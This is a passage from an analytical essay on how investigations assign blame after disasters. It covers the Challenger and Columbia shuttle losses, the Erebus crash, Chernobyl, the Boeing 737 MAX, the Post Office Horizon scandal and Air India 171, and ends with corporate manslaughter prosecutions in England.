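At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, which became half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that they were persuading no one. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then made the decision without the engineers. They reasoned that the first ring could withstand three times the worst erosion seen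 so far, and that the second would seal if the first did not. Kilminster went back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Lund told the Commission that Marshall had always required Thiokol to prove that a booster was ready to fly. That night, without noticing the change, Thiokol's managers had tried unsuccessfully to prove that the booster would fail.

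McDonald, in Florida, kept arguing, and told the Marshall managers that he would not want to explain this launch to a board of inquiry. Late that evening Reinartz and Mulloy called Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area, but neither mentioned the O-rings.

| NASA official | Position | Knowledge of Thiokol's objection before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Project managers at Marshall | Heard the objection and the reversal |
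| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the chain of launch decisions | Learned at 5 a.m. that some at Thiokol had objected and that the matter was settled |
| Arnold Aldrich | Manager of the shuttle programme | None |
| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight at NASA headquarters | None |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | None |

Boisjoly's evidence was stronger than anyone realised. The managers had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which were spread over the whole range from 53°F to 75°F. The Rogers Commission also plotted the undamaged flights, which nobody at NASA or Morton Thiokol had done, and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above but on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a one in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights included all four of the coldest.

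### Two verdicts on the same decision

The Rogers Commission named the failed joint as the cause of the accident and the flawed decision to launch as the contributing cause. It criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upward. It concluded that Thiokol's managers, urged by Marshall, had overruled their own engineers "to accommodate a major customer". It believed the senior officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

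The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (October 1986) accepted that Marshall should have passed the warning on, but considered poor communication a lesser problem than years of bad technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors. Those people had known about the joint, since Marshall and Thiokol had briefed NASA headquarters on it in detail in August 1985. Nobody suggested grounding the fleet, and NASA chose to keep flying during a 27-month programme of repairs. The committee found no evidence that middle managers had suppressed anything they themselves considered significant, or that telling Aldrich and Moore would have changed the outcome.

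Thomas and Lucas both testified that they would have opposed the launch had they known what the hearings later revealed. They said so after seven people had died, when the danger looked obvious in hindsight and both had good reason to distance themselves from the decision. Aldrich's response to a warning he did receive is a better guide to how managers would have acted. On the morning of the launch, thick ice covered parts of the pad, and Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told him it could not assure him that it was safe to fly. NASA's engineers calculated that the falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich went ahead.

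The ice did not cause the accident, and Rockwell, unlike Thiokol at first, never plainly asked for a delay. But if Reinartz had called Aldrich at midnight, he would have had to report that Thiokol had objected, reconsidered, and now recommended in writing that the launch go ahead. It is far from certain that Aldrich would have stopped the countdown.

The committee also criticised itself. It found that pressure to reach 24 flights a year, a rate NASA had never come near, had contributed directly to unsafe launches, and that Congress and the White House had helped create this pressure by demanding a reliable shuttle service at competitive prices. The committee had authorised the shuttle's funds and so had an interest in blaming NASA's engineering, which gives its admission about Congress some weight.

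### The normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that both the public and the official inquiry had misunderstood Mulloy and his colleagues. She studied the records of earlier flights and concluded that they had mostly followed the rules, whereas many people believed that ambitious managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. When an O-ring came back burned, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and recorded their decision. The next burned ring worried them less because it resembled the last. Each decision went only slightly beyond the one before, so nobody had to feel reckless. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

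NASA required its projects to log every in-flight anomaly, and the logs went to Aldrich's office. Aldrich told the Rogers Commission that he had searched them after the accident and found no record of O-ring erosion, because the booster project no longer classed it as an anomaly. The designers had never expected this damage, but the project had come to treat it as too ordinary to report.

The engineers who objected the night before the launch had also taken part in this. McDonald had signed the December letter asking NASA to close the erosion problem. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying at normal temperatures, because tests suggested that the second ring would seal in the first fraction of a second. These facts make it harder to divide the people involved into honest engineers and reckless managers, though they do not discredit the engineers' warning.

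Vaughan objected that the official account made middle managers look like rule-breakers while leaving the decisions of more powerful people largely unexamined. NASA waived a safety constraint six times, but waivers were a routine procedure there, with their own paperwork. The House committee found that NASA's managers did not agree on what counted as a launch constraint. Mulloy maintained that the teleconference had broken no rule, because no launch criterion covered the temperature of the joint and his level of management was entitled to settle such a question.

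That defence is weaker for Reinartz. The House Committee on Science and Technology thought he might have violated NASA's policy on readiness reviews by failing to report the teleconference to headquarters. Aldrich, too, said the programme's rules required managers to report critical problems to him.

Vaughan's claims about the people at the top were better supported. The Rogers Commission's findings on the launch decision concern Marshall and Thiokol, although it also discussed the pressure of the flight schedule and recorded that in 1973 NASA's evaluators had ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design and development. NASA chose the company mainly because it was cheap. Mulloy had to explain a remark about April on television, but nobody had to explain there why the shuttle had so little money and so many flights to make.

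### The case against particular managers

Boisjoly never accepted that the fault lay mainly in the system. In *Ethical Decisions*, he called the managers' private discussion an "unethical decision-making forum" and blamed it for the launch. He had told the Rogers Commission that managers have every right to hear an engineer's advice and decide otherwise, so he was evidently objecting to how they made the decision. After the engineers had made their case, the managers neither polled them nor asked for their help with the final chart.

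According to *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission also concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and that they failed to prevent a predictable accident.

The best argument for this side is that the last night was unlike the earlier reviews. Normalization explains why managers were used to burned rings. It explains less well why they pressed on after a contractor's engineers advised against launching and gave a minimum temperature about 27 degrees above the forecast. Hardy's surprise suggests that he recognised the advice as unusual. One could answer that the managers were so used to the old reasoning that they treated the new advice as a mistake, as Vaughan's theory predicts. But a theory that explains heeding a warning as well as it explains ignoring one can't be used to judge whether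 a manager should have heeded it.

It is more useful to ask what each person knew and could control. Mason and the other three Thiokol managers had heard their engineers' objections in person and could have insisted on a delay, since Hardy had just said he would not launch without their agreement. Marshall's managers knew less. The line was silent during the break, and when Reinartz asked for dissent he heard none. They could fairly believe Thiokol had changed its mind, although they had pushed it to do so. Reinartz is harder to excuse for keeping the matter from Aldrich, because Lovingood had advised him, before the main call began, to pass it on. None of this makes the joint's design or the flight schedule their fault.

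### The foam strike and the missing photographs

Much of this happened again seventeen years later. On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after Columbia's launch, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. Analysts noticed the strike on film the next day. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that the foam had made a hole in one of the panels that protect the wing from heat. During re-entry on 1 February, superheated air entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure from the inside, and Columbia broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land.

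Foam had hit shuttles many times before Columbia's final flight. Two flights earlier, a piece had dented an electronics box on a booster. At the readiness review for the next flight, officials classed foam loss as an "accepted risk" and kept flying. An engineer who argued that the foam had endangered Columbia would have had to contradict that review, in which many of the same people had taken part.

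Engineers wanted to know how badly the foam had damaged the wing, and the US military had satellites and ground telescopes that might photograph it in orbit. In a passage that Spaceflight Now reprinted, the board counted three requests for pictures and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

- **First request.** Bob Page, who led the group studying the launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida. Hale later asked a Defense Department representative to start planning.
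- **Second request.** Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin at NASA on behalf of employees who were assessing the damage. Austin rang the Defense Department's shuttle support office.
- **Third request.** Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage, e-mailed his superiors in engineering and asked whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

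None of the three requests went through the proper channel. On the morning of 22 January, Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, about the approaches he and Hale had made. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Ham probably asked him who wanted the pictures. At 8:30 a.m., within 90 minutes of the request, NASA's liaison officer cancelled it. The engineers took this as a final refusal. Rocha's request had gone through the engineering department, and managers thought the engineers would like to have the pictures but the mission did not need them.

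Ham had poor reasons for her lack of concern. Managers relied on a colleague, an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, who expected only minor repairs after landing. But the foam had probably hit the wing's front panels, which are made of a different material outside his expertise. Ham had also told a meeting the day before that little could be done about foam damage during a flight. The board later judged that a rescue by a second shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

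The most awkward evidence against Ham is an e-mail she sent that same day, in which she wrote that the reasoning for flying after the earlier foam strike "was lousy then and still is". Somebody who had fully normalized the problem would probably not have seen that the argument was weak, so schedule pressure explains her conduct better than habit does. The board thought her attention had moved to the next mission, which she was due to help manage and which NASA might have to postpone if the reasoning did not hold up.

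### Organizational causes with equal weight

The board's chairman, the retired admiral Harold Gehman, widened its inquiry to include NASA's history, budgets and politics. The board complained that investigators too often blame only the last step in a complex process. It concluded that the management of the shuttle programme was as much a cause of the accident as the foam. It cited years of tight budgets, schedule pressure, barriers to sharing safety information within the agency, and the lack of an agreed national goal for human space flight.

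The board used the phrase "as much a cause" to say with authority that replacing the foam would not be enough, and did not base it on any measurement. Its recommendations were less firm on this point. Those that NASA had to carry out before flying again mostly concerned the physical cause, such as preventing foam loss and inspecting the wings in orbit. Most of the organizational ones could wait until the shuttle was back in service. Repairs to a fuel tank are much easier to check than changes to a culture, even when an investigator gives the two causes equal weight in a report.

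The board's agreement with Vaughan is also not independent support for her theory, which began as a criticism of the earlier official inquiry. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a volume published by NASA, she largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents. In that chapter, the board argued that decisions by politicians and NASA's leaders had set both disasters in motion.

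### Confidential witnesses and personal responsibility

The board interviewed about 200 people in confidence so that they would talk openly, which is also why RAIB protects witness statements. Gehman said in April 2003 that the public would never see their testimony (Spaceflight Now, *No 'privileged' testimony or transcripts to be made public*, 2003). If a witness revealed that a meeting had been a sham, the board would look for other evidence and publish that.

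Members of Congress objected. Representative Bart Gordon complained, in a statement that SpaceNews published, after Gehman promised senior committee members the information and then withdrew the offer. Under an eventual compromise, described in SpaceNews' *Agreement Reached With Gehman Board*, the leaders of two congressional committees could read the full statements and allow other members of their committees to do so. This gave elected politicians some means of checking the board's work, but it also meant that the people who controlled NASA's budget could read what witnesses had said under a promise of confidentiality.

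Gehman had said at the start that the board was not looking for guilty people. *The Gehman Board*, a Space Review article by someone who worked on the investigation, reports that Gehman wanted NASA and Congress to deal with individuals. "The members of Congress will be the enforcers," he said, and he removed some material very late in the editing. Most of the staff agreed with the principle, but some wanted to put a little more blame on NASA's past and current leaders and worried that a vague report would give Congress too little to act on.

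The board named individuals in its account. It printed Ham's e-mails and went through her decisions almost hour by hour, but it listed budgets, priorities and culture as organizational causes. A reader looking for a culprit would find Ham much more easily than any of the officials who had set the shuttle's budget. The board's evidence was far more detailed for the 16 days of the flight than for the previous 30 years, which had much the same effect as naming her as a cause.

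When the board reported, Gehman told Congress that the managers involved should answer personally for their part. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, avoided naming them. He thought they had shown bad judgment at worst, and CBS News quoted him as saying that accountability did not require "a public execution". He pointed out that new people had filled 15 of the programme's top management posts since the accident. This let him suggest that people had been held accountable without saying what anyone had done wrong. Managers also retire or move for other reasons, however, so the turnover does not show that NASA had punished 15 people.

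### Where the blame settled

Nobody went to prison for either accident, and the main penalties were to people's careers. After Challenger, Mulloy and Lucas retired from NASA in 1986. Aldrich, whom they had not told about the teleconference, was promoted to run the shuttle programme from headquarters. After Columbia, NASA moved Ham out of mission management, and her superior, Ron Dittemore, left the agency. Hale, who had tried to get the photographs, became head of the shuttle programme in 2005. O'Keefe remained administrator until 2005.

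The Thiokol engineers fared badly even though they had been right. After McDonald and Boisjoly testified about the teleconference, the company took away much of their responsibility. Members of the Rogers Commission protested, and Thiokol then put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. That summer a Thiokol executive told the House committee that the company was proud of the employees who had testified, naming both Boisjoly and Kilminster. Boisjoly went on sick leave within months and never returned to work there. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for trying to stop the launch. Ebeling, who had called the first meeting, still blamed himself 30 years later.

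No inquiry into the Challenger or Columbia accident blamed the astronauts, so neither case fits the simple claim that blame falls on the operator. The Columbia board specifically considered the crew's performance and ruled it out as a cause. These findings are only weak evidence that investigators treat operators fairly, because neither crew had made a mistake that could be blamed. Investigators might have treated an astronaut who had pressed a wrong button very differently.

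The theories that predict blame will move up the hierarchy after a very public disaster fit these cases only a little better. Blame moved past the crews but stopped at Mulloy, Reinartz and Ham, well below the people who had set the budgets and the schedule. These managers had far more control than a train driver or a nurse, and some of the criticism of them was deserved. But like operators, they had made the last decisions before the accidents, and investigators could reconstruct those decisions from e-mails, charts and the memories of everyone on the call.

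## Accidents in which a second inquiry revised the blame

The two inquiries into the Challenger disaster had much the same evidence but disagreed about how far up the hierarchy the blame should go. Sometimes inquiries disagree more sharply, with one blaming the operators and a later one clearing them or moving most of the blame to a company, a designer or a government.

Comparing two inquiries into the same accident is useful because the crew, the weather and the number of dead stay the same, whereas a count of causes covers different accidents. Hindsight can't easily explain a change of verdict, since both sets of investigators know the outcome. The explanation probably lies in what each inquiry had to decide, what evidence it had, or who stood to lose from the answer. These are hard to separate because they tend to change together, and the second inquiry also has more time and can build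 on the first.

### The crash on Mount Erebus

On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight over Antarctica flew into the lower slopes of Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. The aircraft was in clear air below the cloud, but the crew had encountered a whiteout, in which a snow-covered slope under an overcast sky looks like flat ground.

The autopilot was following a route from the airline's computer. According to the Court of Appeal of New Zealand (1981), a member of the navigation staff thought he must have typed the longitude of the southernmost point as 164°48′ instead of 166°48′. As a result, the flight plan from 1978 led down the flat ice of McMurdo Sound, well west of Mount Erebus. Shortly before the fatal flight, the navigation staff changed the figure. They said they believed they were moving the point only slightly. The new track ran straight at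 the mountain, and nobody told the crew about the change.

Ron Chippindale, the government's chief inspector of air accidents, reported in May 1980 that the probable cause was the captain's decision to continue at low level towards an area where the ground and horizon were hard to make out, while the crew were unsure of their position. The government had already announced a Royal Commission under a judge, Peter Mahon, who heard evidence for 75 days and reached the opposite conclusion.

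In the New Zealand Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981), Mahon listed ten factors, including the whiteout and the captain's decision to descend to 1,500 feet, and wrote that the crash would not have happened without all ten. The airline's lawyers asked him to stop there. Mahon agreed that a list was enough for preventing accidents, but his terms of reference required him to decide whether anybody's culpable act or omission had contributed. He found that only two factors qualified: nobody had given the crew a map with the computer track drawn on it, and nobody had told them that the track had changed. He held the airline responsible for both, and the government's Civil Aviation Division partly responsible for the first. He called the unannounced change the single dominant cause and cleared the crew of any error that contributed to the crash.

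The judge, who was told to look for culpable acts, named an organizational cause, while the safety investigator named the captain's decision. Catino's contrast between courts and safety investigators would lead us to expect the reverse. But a judge looking for fault has to ask what each person knew, and Captain Collins did not know that the track had moved. An investigator looking only for a cause can name a decision even if the person who made it was blameless.

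Mahon called the change "dominant" because it operated from before take-off until the impact. This reason is not very convincing, because the captain's trust in the navigation system, which was also on Mahon's list, operated over the same period. The difference is that it was reasonable for the captain to trust the system but unreasonable for the airline not to tell him about the change. Mahon therefore presented a judgement about fault as one about causes.

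Chippindale had already disclosed the change of track in his report. The new evidence concerned what the crew believed. Collins's wife and two daughters testified that he had plotted the route on an atlas and two maps at home the night before the flight. Mahon inferred that he had worked from a print-out with the old figures and so had every reason to think he was over the Sound. According to NZHistory's *The Inquiry and Mahon's report*, Gordon Vette, an Air New Zealand captain, had also researched the accident and argued that the briefing and the whiteout had misled the crew. Chippindale thought the cockpit recording showed the flight engineers voicing growing alarm, while Mahon found that neither had expressed any doubt to the pilots.

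Several people had an interest in the first verdict. The state owned the airline, and Chippindale's office belonged to the same ministry as the division that supervised the airline. These ties do not show that Chippindale was biased, and he had published the fact that most embarrassed the airline. The airline's own conduct is more suspicious. Mahon found that its chief executive, Morrie Davis, had decided soon after the crash that the crew alone were to blame. Davis had also ordered staff to shred surplus copies of documents about the Antarctic flights. He said this was to keep them from the press.

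Mahon argued more generally that others can attribute almost any mistake to pilots who have died. If the cloud had parted for a moment and the crew had seen the mountain and climbed away, there would still have been an inquiry, but Collins would have attended with his maps and notes, and the airline's managers would have been on the defensive from the start.

| Who judged | Year | Question | View of the crew |
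|---|---|---|---|
| Chippindale | 1980 | What probably caused the crash | The captain should not have flown on at low level |
| Mahon | 1981 | What caused it, and whether anybody was culpable | No error that contributed |
| Court of Appeal | 1981 | Whether Mahon had acted lawfully and fairly | None given |
| Privy Council in London | 1983 | Whether the Court of Appeal was right | None given |
| A US judge | 1988 | Whether American air traffic controllers were to blame | At fault, together with the airline |
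| Prime minister Jacinda Ardern | 2019 | A public apology | Not responsible |

Mahon lost in both appeal courts, but not over the cause of the crash. He had written that the airline's witnesses told "an orchestrated litany of lies". The Court of Appeal of New Zealand held that this finding exceeded his powers and was unfair because he had not given the people he accused a proper chance to answer. Mahon had been right to worry about condemning pilots who could not reply, but he treated the managers in a similar way. The Privy Council upheld the ruling, though *Privy Council Judgement*, a page on the pilots' association's website erebus.co.nz, quotes the Council as referring to the airline's "inexcusable blunders and slipshod administrative practices".

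Chippindale never changed his mind, and in 1982 he repeated that the crew should have fixed their position with the available navigation aids before descending. NZHistory's *Court action following Erebus disaster inquiry* reports that Rochford Hughes, the retired air marshal who had given the Commission technical advice, partly agreed. Hughes blamed organizational failure but thought the pilot should not have trusted the navigation system implicitly. Mahon answered that a plotted track and a very accurate system had left the crew in no doubt about where they were.

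Hughes's position seems the fairest. A more suspicious captain might have saved the aircraft, so saying that the crew made no contributing error goes a little too far. But the airline had put the crew on a course they did not know about, in a place Collins had never visited, and it knew or should have known that its pilots flew low there. Davis was scapegoating the crew when he blamed them alone, even if Chippindale was right about the navigation aids.

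Official acceptance took much longer. NZHistory's *Erebus accident* records that Ardern apologised 40 years after the crash for the actions of an airline "then in full state ownership".

### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of its emergency electricity supply. In late August, Soviet experts presented their account at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The agency's safety advisers (INSAG) then had one week to write a report, now called INSAG-1.

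The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) mainly described what the operators had done wrong. It said they had run the reactor at very low power, switched off important safety systems, and deliberately broken the rules by withdrawing most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. The report mentioned that the reactor was unstable at low power, but treated this as a condition the operators had made dangerous. It called its conclusions provisional and said it would be surprising if every detail proved correct.

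Time's *Soviet Union Anatomy of a Catastrophe* quoted Andronik Petrosyants, chairman of the Soviet state committee for peaceful nuclear energy, as blaming the Chernobyl accident on "gross violations of operating regulations by the workers". The Soviet government had brought 15 reactors of this type into operation, so it had the motive Perrow described to blame the operators rather than the design.

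Western experts accepted the same story for a different reason. According to the trade magazine NEI, they wanted to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries. They stressed the differences between Soviet and Western reactors but also endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error.

The advisers revised their account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. They had new analyses from several countries and reports by two Soviet committees, one of which listed ways the reactor's design breached safety standards. They admitted that in 1986 they had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to develop another.

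Two design features mattered most. The first was the effect of steam. The water that cooled the reactor also absorbed some neutrons. When it boiled, the steam absorbed fewer, so the reaction sped up, produced more heat and boiled more water. The designers' documents described steam as slowing the reaction, but on the night of the accident it sped the reaction up.

The other was the design of the control rods. Below the absorbing part of most rods hung a length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When a rod was fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the reactor with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. If the operators then pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite moved down and pushed that water aside, so the reaction at the bottom of the reactor briefly sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go in completely. Pressing the button could therefore make the reactor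 surge, and this may have set off the final explosion. Engineers had noticed the effect at another Soviet plant in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it.

The operators also had poor information. They were supposed to keep the equivalent of a minimum number of rods in the reactor, but the equipment that calculated this number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to do so. At low power they had to rely largely on intuition and experience, and few of them had ever worked in those conditions. The advisers also withdrew some of the alleged violations, such as running the reactor at such low power, which no rule had forbidden at the time.

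INSAG-7 only partly revised the blame placed on the Chernobyl operators. In its published summary, the IAEA said that its advisers stood by their general conclusions of 1986, and INSAG-7 still called some of the operators' actions ill-judged. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test and gone to prison for it, thought this too harsh, and argued in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (Dyatlov, 1995) that the new account was still inaccurate. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody had told the operators that the emergency shutdown button could raise the reactor's power. They knew they were bending some rules but did not know why the rules mattered, which reduces their blame a good deal but does not remove it.

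The advisers' mandate had hardly changed, and they revised their view because they had better evidence. They had lacked that evidence in 1986 largely because the Soviet state controlled it, so the effects of evidence and interest are hard to separate here.

### Three Mile Island

The 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident led to a smaller shift in blame. A relief valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor, but the operators believed there was too much water and cut the flow. Elish notes that they had no gauge that directly measured the reactor's water level and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full, which misled them.

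The first official accounts and headlines about the 1979 Three Mile Island accident stressed human error. The presidential commission under John Kemeny, which reported that October, gave much more space to training, control-room design and the regulator. It also described an incident at another plant 18 months earlier, in which operators had responded to a stuck valve in the same way. The manufacturer's engineers had urged the company to warn its customers, but it had not.

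Kemeny's commission still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". It meant to include managers and regulators, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean the people in the control room. Even when an inquiry revises its explanation, the public may remember wording that seems to blame the operators.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. No official inquiry began by blaming the pilots alone, so this is not strictly a case of a second inquiry revising the blame. Early suspicion of the pilots came from Boeing and its defenders. After the first crash, Boeing pointed out that another crew had flown the same aircraft the day before, met the same fault and landed safely. After the second,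 its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that the pilots had not completely followed procedures. A Republican congressman, Sam Graves, told a hearing that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Software called MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down. It relied on a single sensor. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots pulled it up. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed.

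The House transportation committee's Democratic majority published the fullest account in September 2020, after 18 months of work with Boeing's internal documents. It blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by its managers and very weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down anything new. Its engineers assumed that a pilot would react to a malfunction within four seconds, but one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that Boeing cited the system's success on a military tanker as evidence of safety, although the airliner's version differed in ways the company did not explain to pilots.

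Indonesia's investigators still listed the crew's poor coordination among nine contributing factors. When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, the American and French investigation boards agreed that Boeing's MCAS software had played a central part but complained that the report said too little about how the crew handled the aircraft. Ethiopia's government owns Ethiopian Airlines, and Boeing is a major American exporter, so both countries had an interest in where the blame fell.

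The criminal cases shifted the blame again, this time to Boeing's technical pilots. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for deceiving the FAA, most of it compensation for airlines and only $243.6 million a criminal penalty. The agreement attributed the deception to two technical pilots and stated that senior management had not facilitated it. Prosecutors then charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, who had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him how much more powerful they had made the system. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours.

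The acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove fraud, but it does not establish who else was responsible. No senior Boeing executive stood trial. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. Prosecutors agreed to drop the case in a 2025 settlement worth about $1.1 billion, including money for the families, and the judge reluctantly dismissed it that November.

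### The Post Office Horizon scandal

The largest British case of this kind involved accounting software rather than an accident. From 1999 the Post Office gave its branches a system called Horizon, built by the computer company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office assumed that the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, had lost or stolen it. Courts convicted about 1,000 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences, mostly after prosecutions by the Post Office.

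These people were operators in much the same position as a pilot with a false instrument reading. They could see that the figures were wrong but could not look inside the system to find out why. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. The Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, so its interest in the first verdict was stronger than Air New Zealand's.

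The evidence came out only through a civil case by more than 500 sub-postmasters. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report, on the human cost and compensation, in July 2025. He found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. He also concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, while the organization maintained the fiction that the system's data were always accurate. He left the detailed question of responsibility to later volumes.

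Perrow's argument about power fits this case well. New Zealand's pilots had a union that sent lawyers to the Royal Commission, which cleared Collins within 17 months of the crash. The sub-postmasters' federation sided with the Post Office for years, and many sub-postmasters waited two decades to be cleared.

### Air India flight 171

The inquiry into the 2025 Air India crash at Ahmedabad has not yet reached a first verdict. The Boeing 787 crashed just after take-off on 12 June, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. A month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) reported that the switches controlling fuel to both engines had moved to "cutoff" seconds after take-off. It briefly paraphrased an exchange from the cockpit recording, in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel and the other answered that he had not.

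The AAIB did not say which pilot was which or how the switches had moved. The Wall Street Journal soon reported that American officials suspected the captain. The captain's father asked India's Supreme Court for an independent inquiry, and a judge told him in November 2025 that nobody could blame his son.

Others suspect the AAIB of protecting the manufacturers. In *Remembering AI-171*, Lazar (2026), who knew members of the crew, called the preliminary report a "hatchet job", saying it cast suspicion on a pilot and spared the makers of the aircraft and engines. An interviewee in *AI 171 Crash* (Zore, 2026) said many people felt the AAIB was under pressure not to implicate Boeing or the engine maker GE, because doing so could lead to American job losses. The economic interest in avoiding that finding is real, but a widespread feeling is not evidence that anyone applied pressure.

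By July 2026 the investigation was in its final stages. The Express Tribune's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026) reported that it had included a psychological autopsy, a study of a dead person's state of mind, but that the official filing did not name the person. In August India's pilots' federation asked for a formal hearing before the AAIB completed its report, according to IANS's *AI-171 crash probe* (2026). Jagran's *एअर इंडिया विमान हादसा* reported that the investigation was still in its final phase in late September and that the federation was asking investigators not to ignore technical evidence.

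Mahon's warning about pilots who cannot answer is a reason to be careful here, but not to assume innocence. Blaming a pilot would not be scapegoating if he moved the switches deliberately, but it would be one of the worst examples on record if an electrical fault cut the fuel.

### When the first verdict holds

These cases can show how a first inquiry goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Most accidents never get a second inquiry. People usually have to fight for one, and they are more likely to do so when they have good grounds for thinking the first was wrong. These cases are also famous because the verdict changed, and there is little reason to write a book about a second inquiry that agrees with the first.

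A later inquiry can also be the less reliable one. In April 2010 a Polish air force jet carrying President Lech Kaczyński crashed in fog while approaching Smolensk in Russia, killing all 96 people on board. Russian investigators blamed the crew. Poland had strong reasons to resist that verdict, and its own commission criticised the Russian controllers. But in 2011 the commission also found that the crew had descended too low without being able to see the ground, and that their air force regiment had trained them badly.

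After a change of government, the defence minister, Antoni Macierewicz, set up a new subcommittee in 2016. Like most second inquiries, it had several years and the earlier commission's work to build on, but Macierewicz had long insisted that explosions destroyed the aircraft. In 2022 the subcommittee, which he chaired by then, announced the same conclusion. The next government dissolved it in December 2023 and returned to the 2011 findings.

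## Who is prosecuted and dismissed after accidents

Mahon held the airline responsible for the 257 deaths on Mount Erebus, but New Zealand prosecuted neither the airline nor its managers. Britain imprisoned Robert Morgan, who drove the train in the Purley crash. A country could prosecute mainly operators even if its accident investigators were scrupulously fair.

To find out whether frontline operators are scapegoated, we would want to know how many operators, managers and companies contributed to accidents, and what share of each group was charged or dismissed. Nobody seems to publish these figures. There are counts of prosecutions, some much better than others, and a few well-documented cases.

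### Why a person is easier to charge than a company

To convict someone of manslaughter, a prosecutor has to prove that the person's own act or omission caused a death. This can be fairly simple with a driver or a nurse, because a data recorder or drug chart shows the act, and the death followed within hours. A decision to run a ward with fewer staff may have passed through several committees over two years, and perhaps no committee member did anything that looks like a crime.

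English law long made companies even harder to convict. As the law firm HSF Kramer explains, a company was guilty only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" had committed the offence. This was easier to prove against a six-person firm, where the owner may both write the rules and stand beside the machine, than against a railway company, where the directors work away from the track and the people who know about a badly placed signal are too junior to represent the company. After the Southall crash of 1997, a judge threw out manslaughter charges against Great Western Trains for this reason, and the company paid a £1.5 million fine under health and safety law.

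Parliament then passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, under which prosecutors no longer need to show that an individual director was guilty. They must prove a gross breach of the duty of care, and that the way senior management ran the organisation was a substantial part of that breach. Kingsley Napley (2026), another law firm, calls this a high hurdle. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter* lists 40 prosecutions between 2011 and 2023, of which 29 ended in a guilty verdict or plea. In Scotland, trade unions could find no prosecutions, according to the safety charity RoSPA.

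In *Deadly oversight*, the campaigner Mick Holder (2024) recalls that supporters of the Act had projected about 45 cases a year, and complains that the few so far have involved "business minnows". Roper (2022) thinks the gap between expected and actual cases is smaller than it looks. Roper sees the Act as a clear improvement on what came before, and thinks the main obstacle is probably the difficulty of enforcing it, not its wording.

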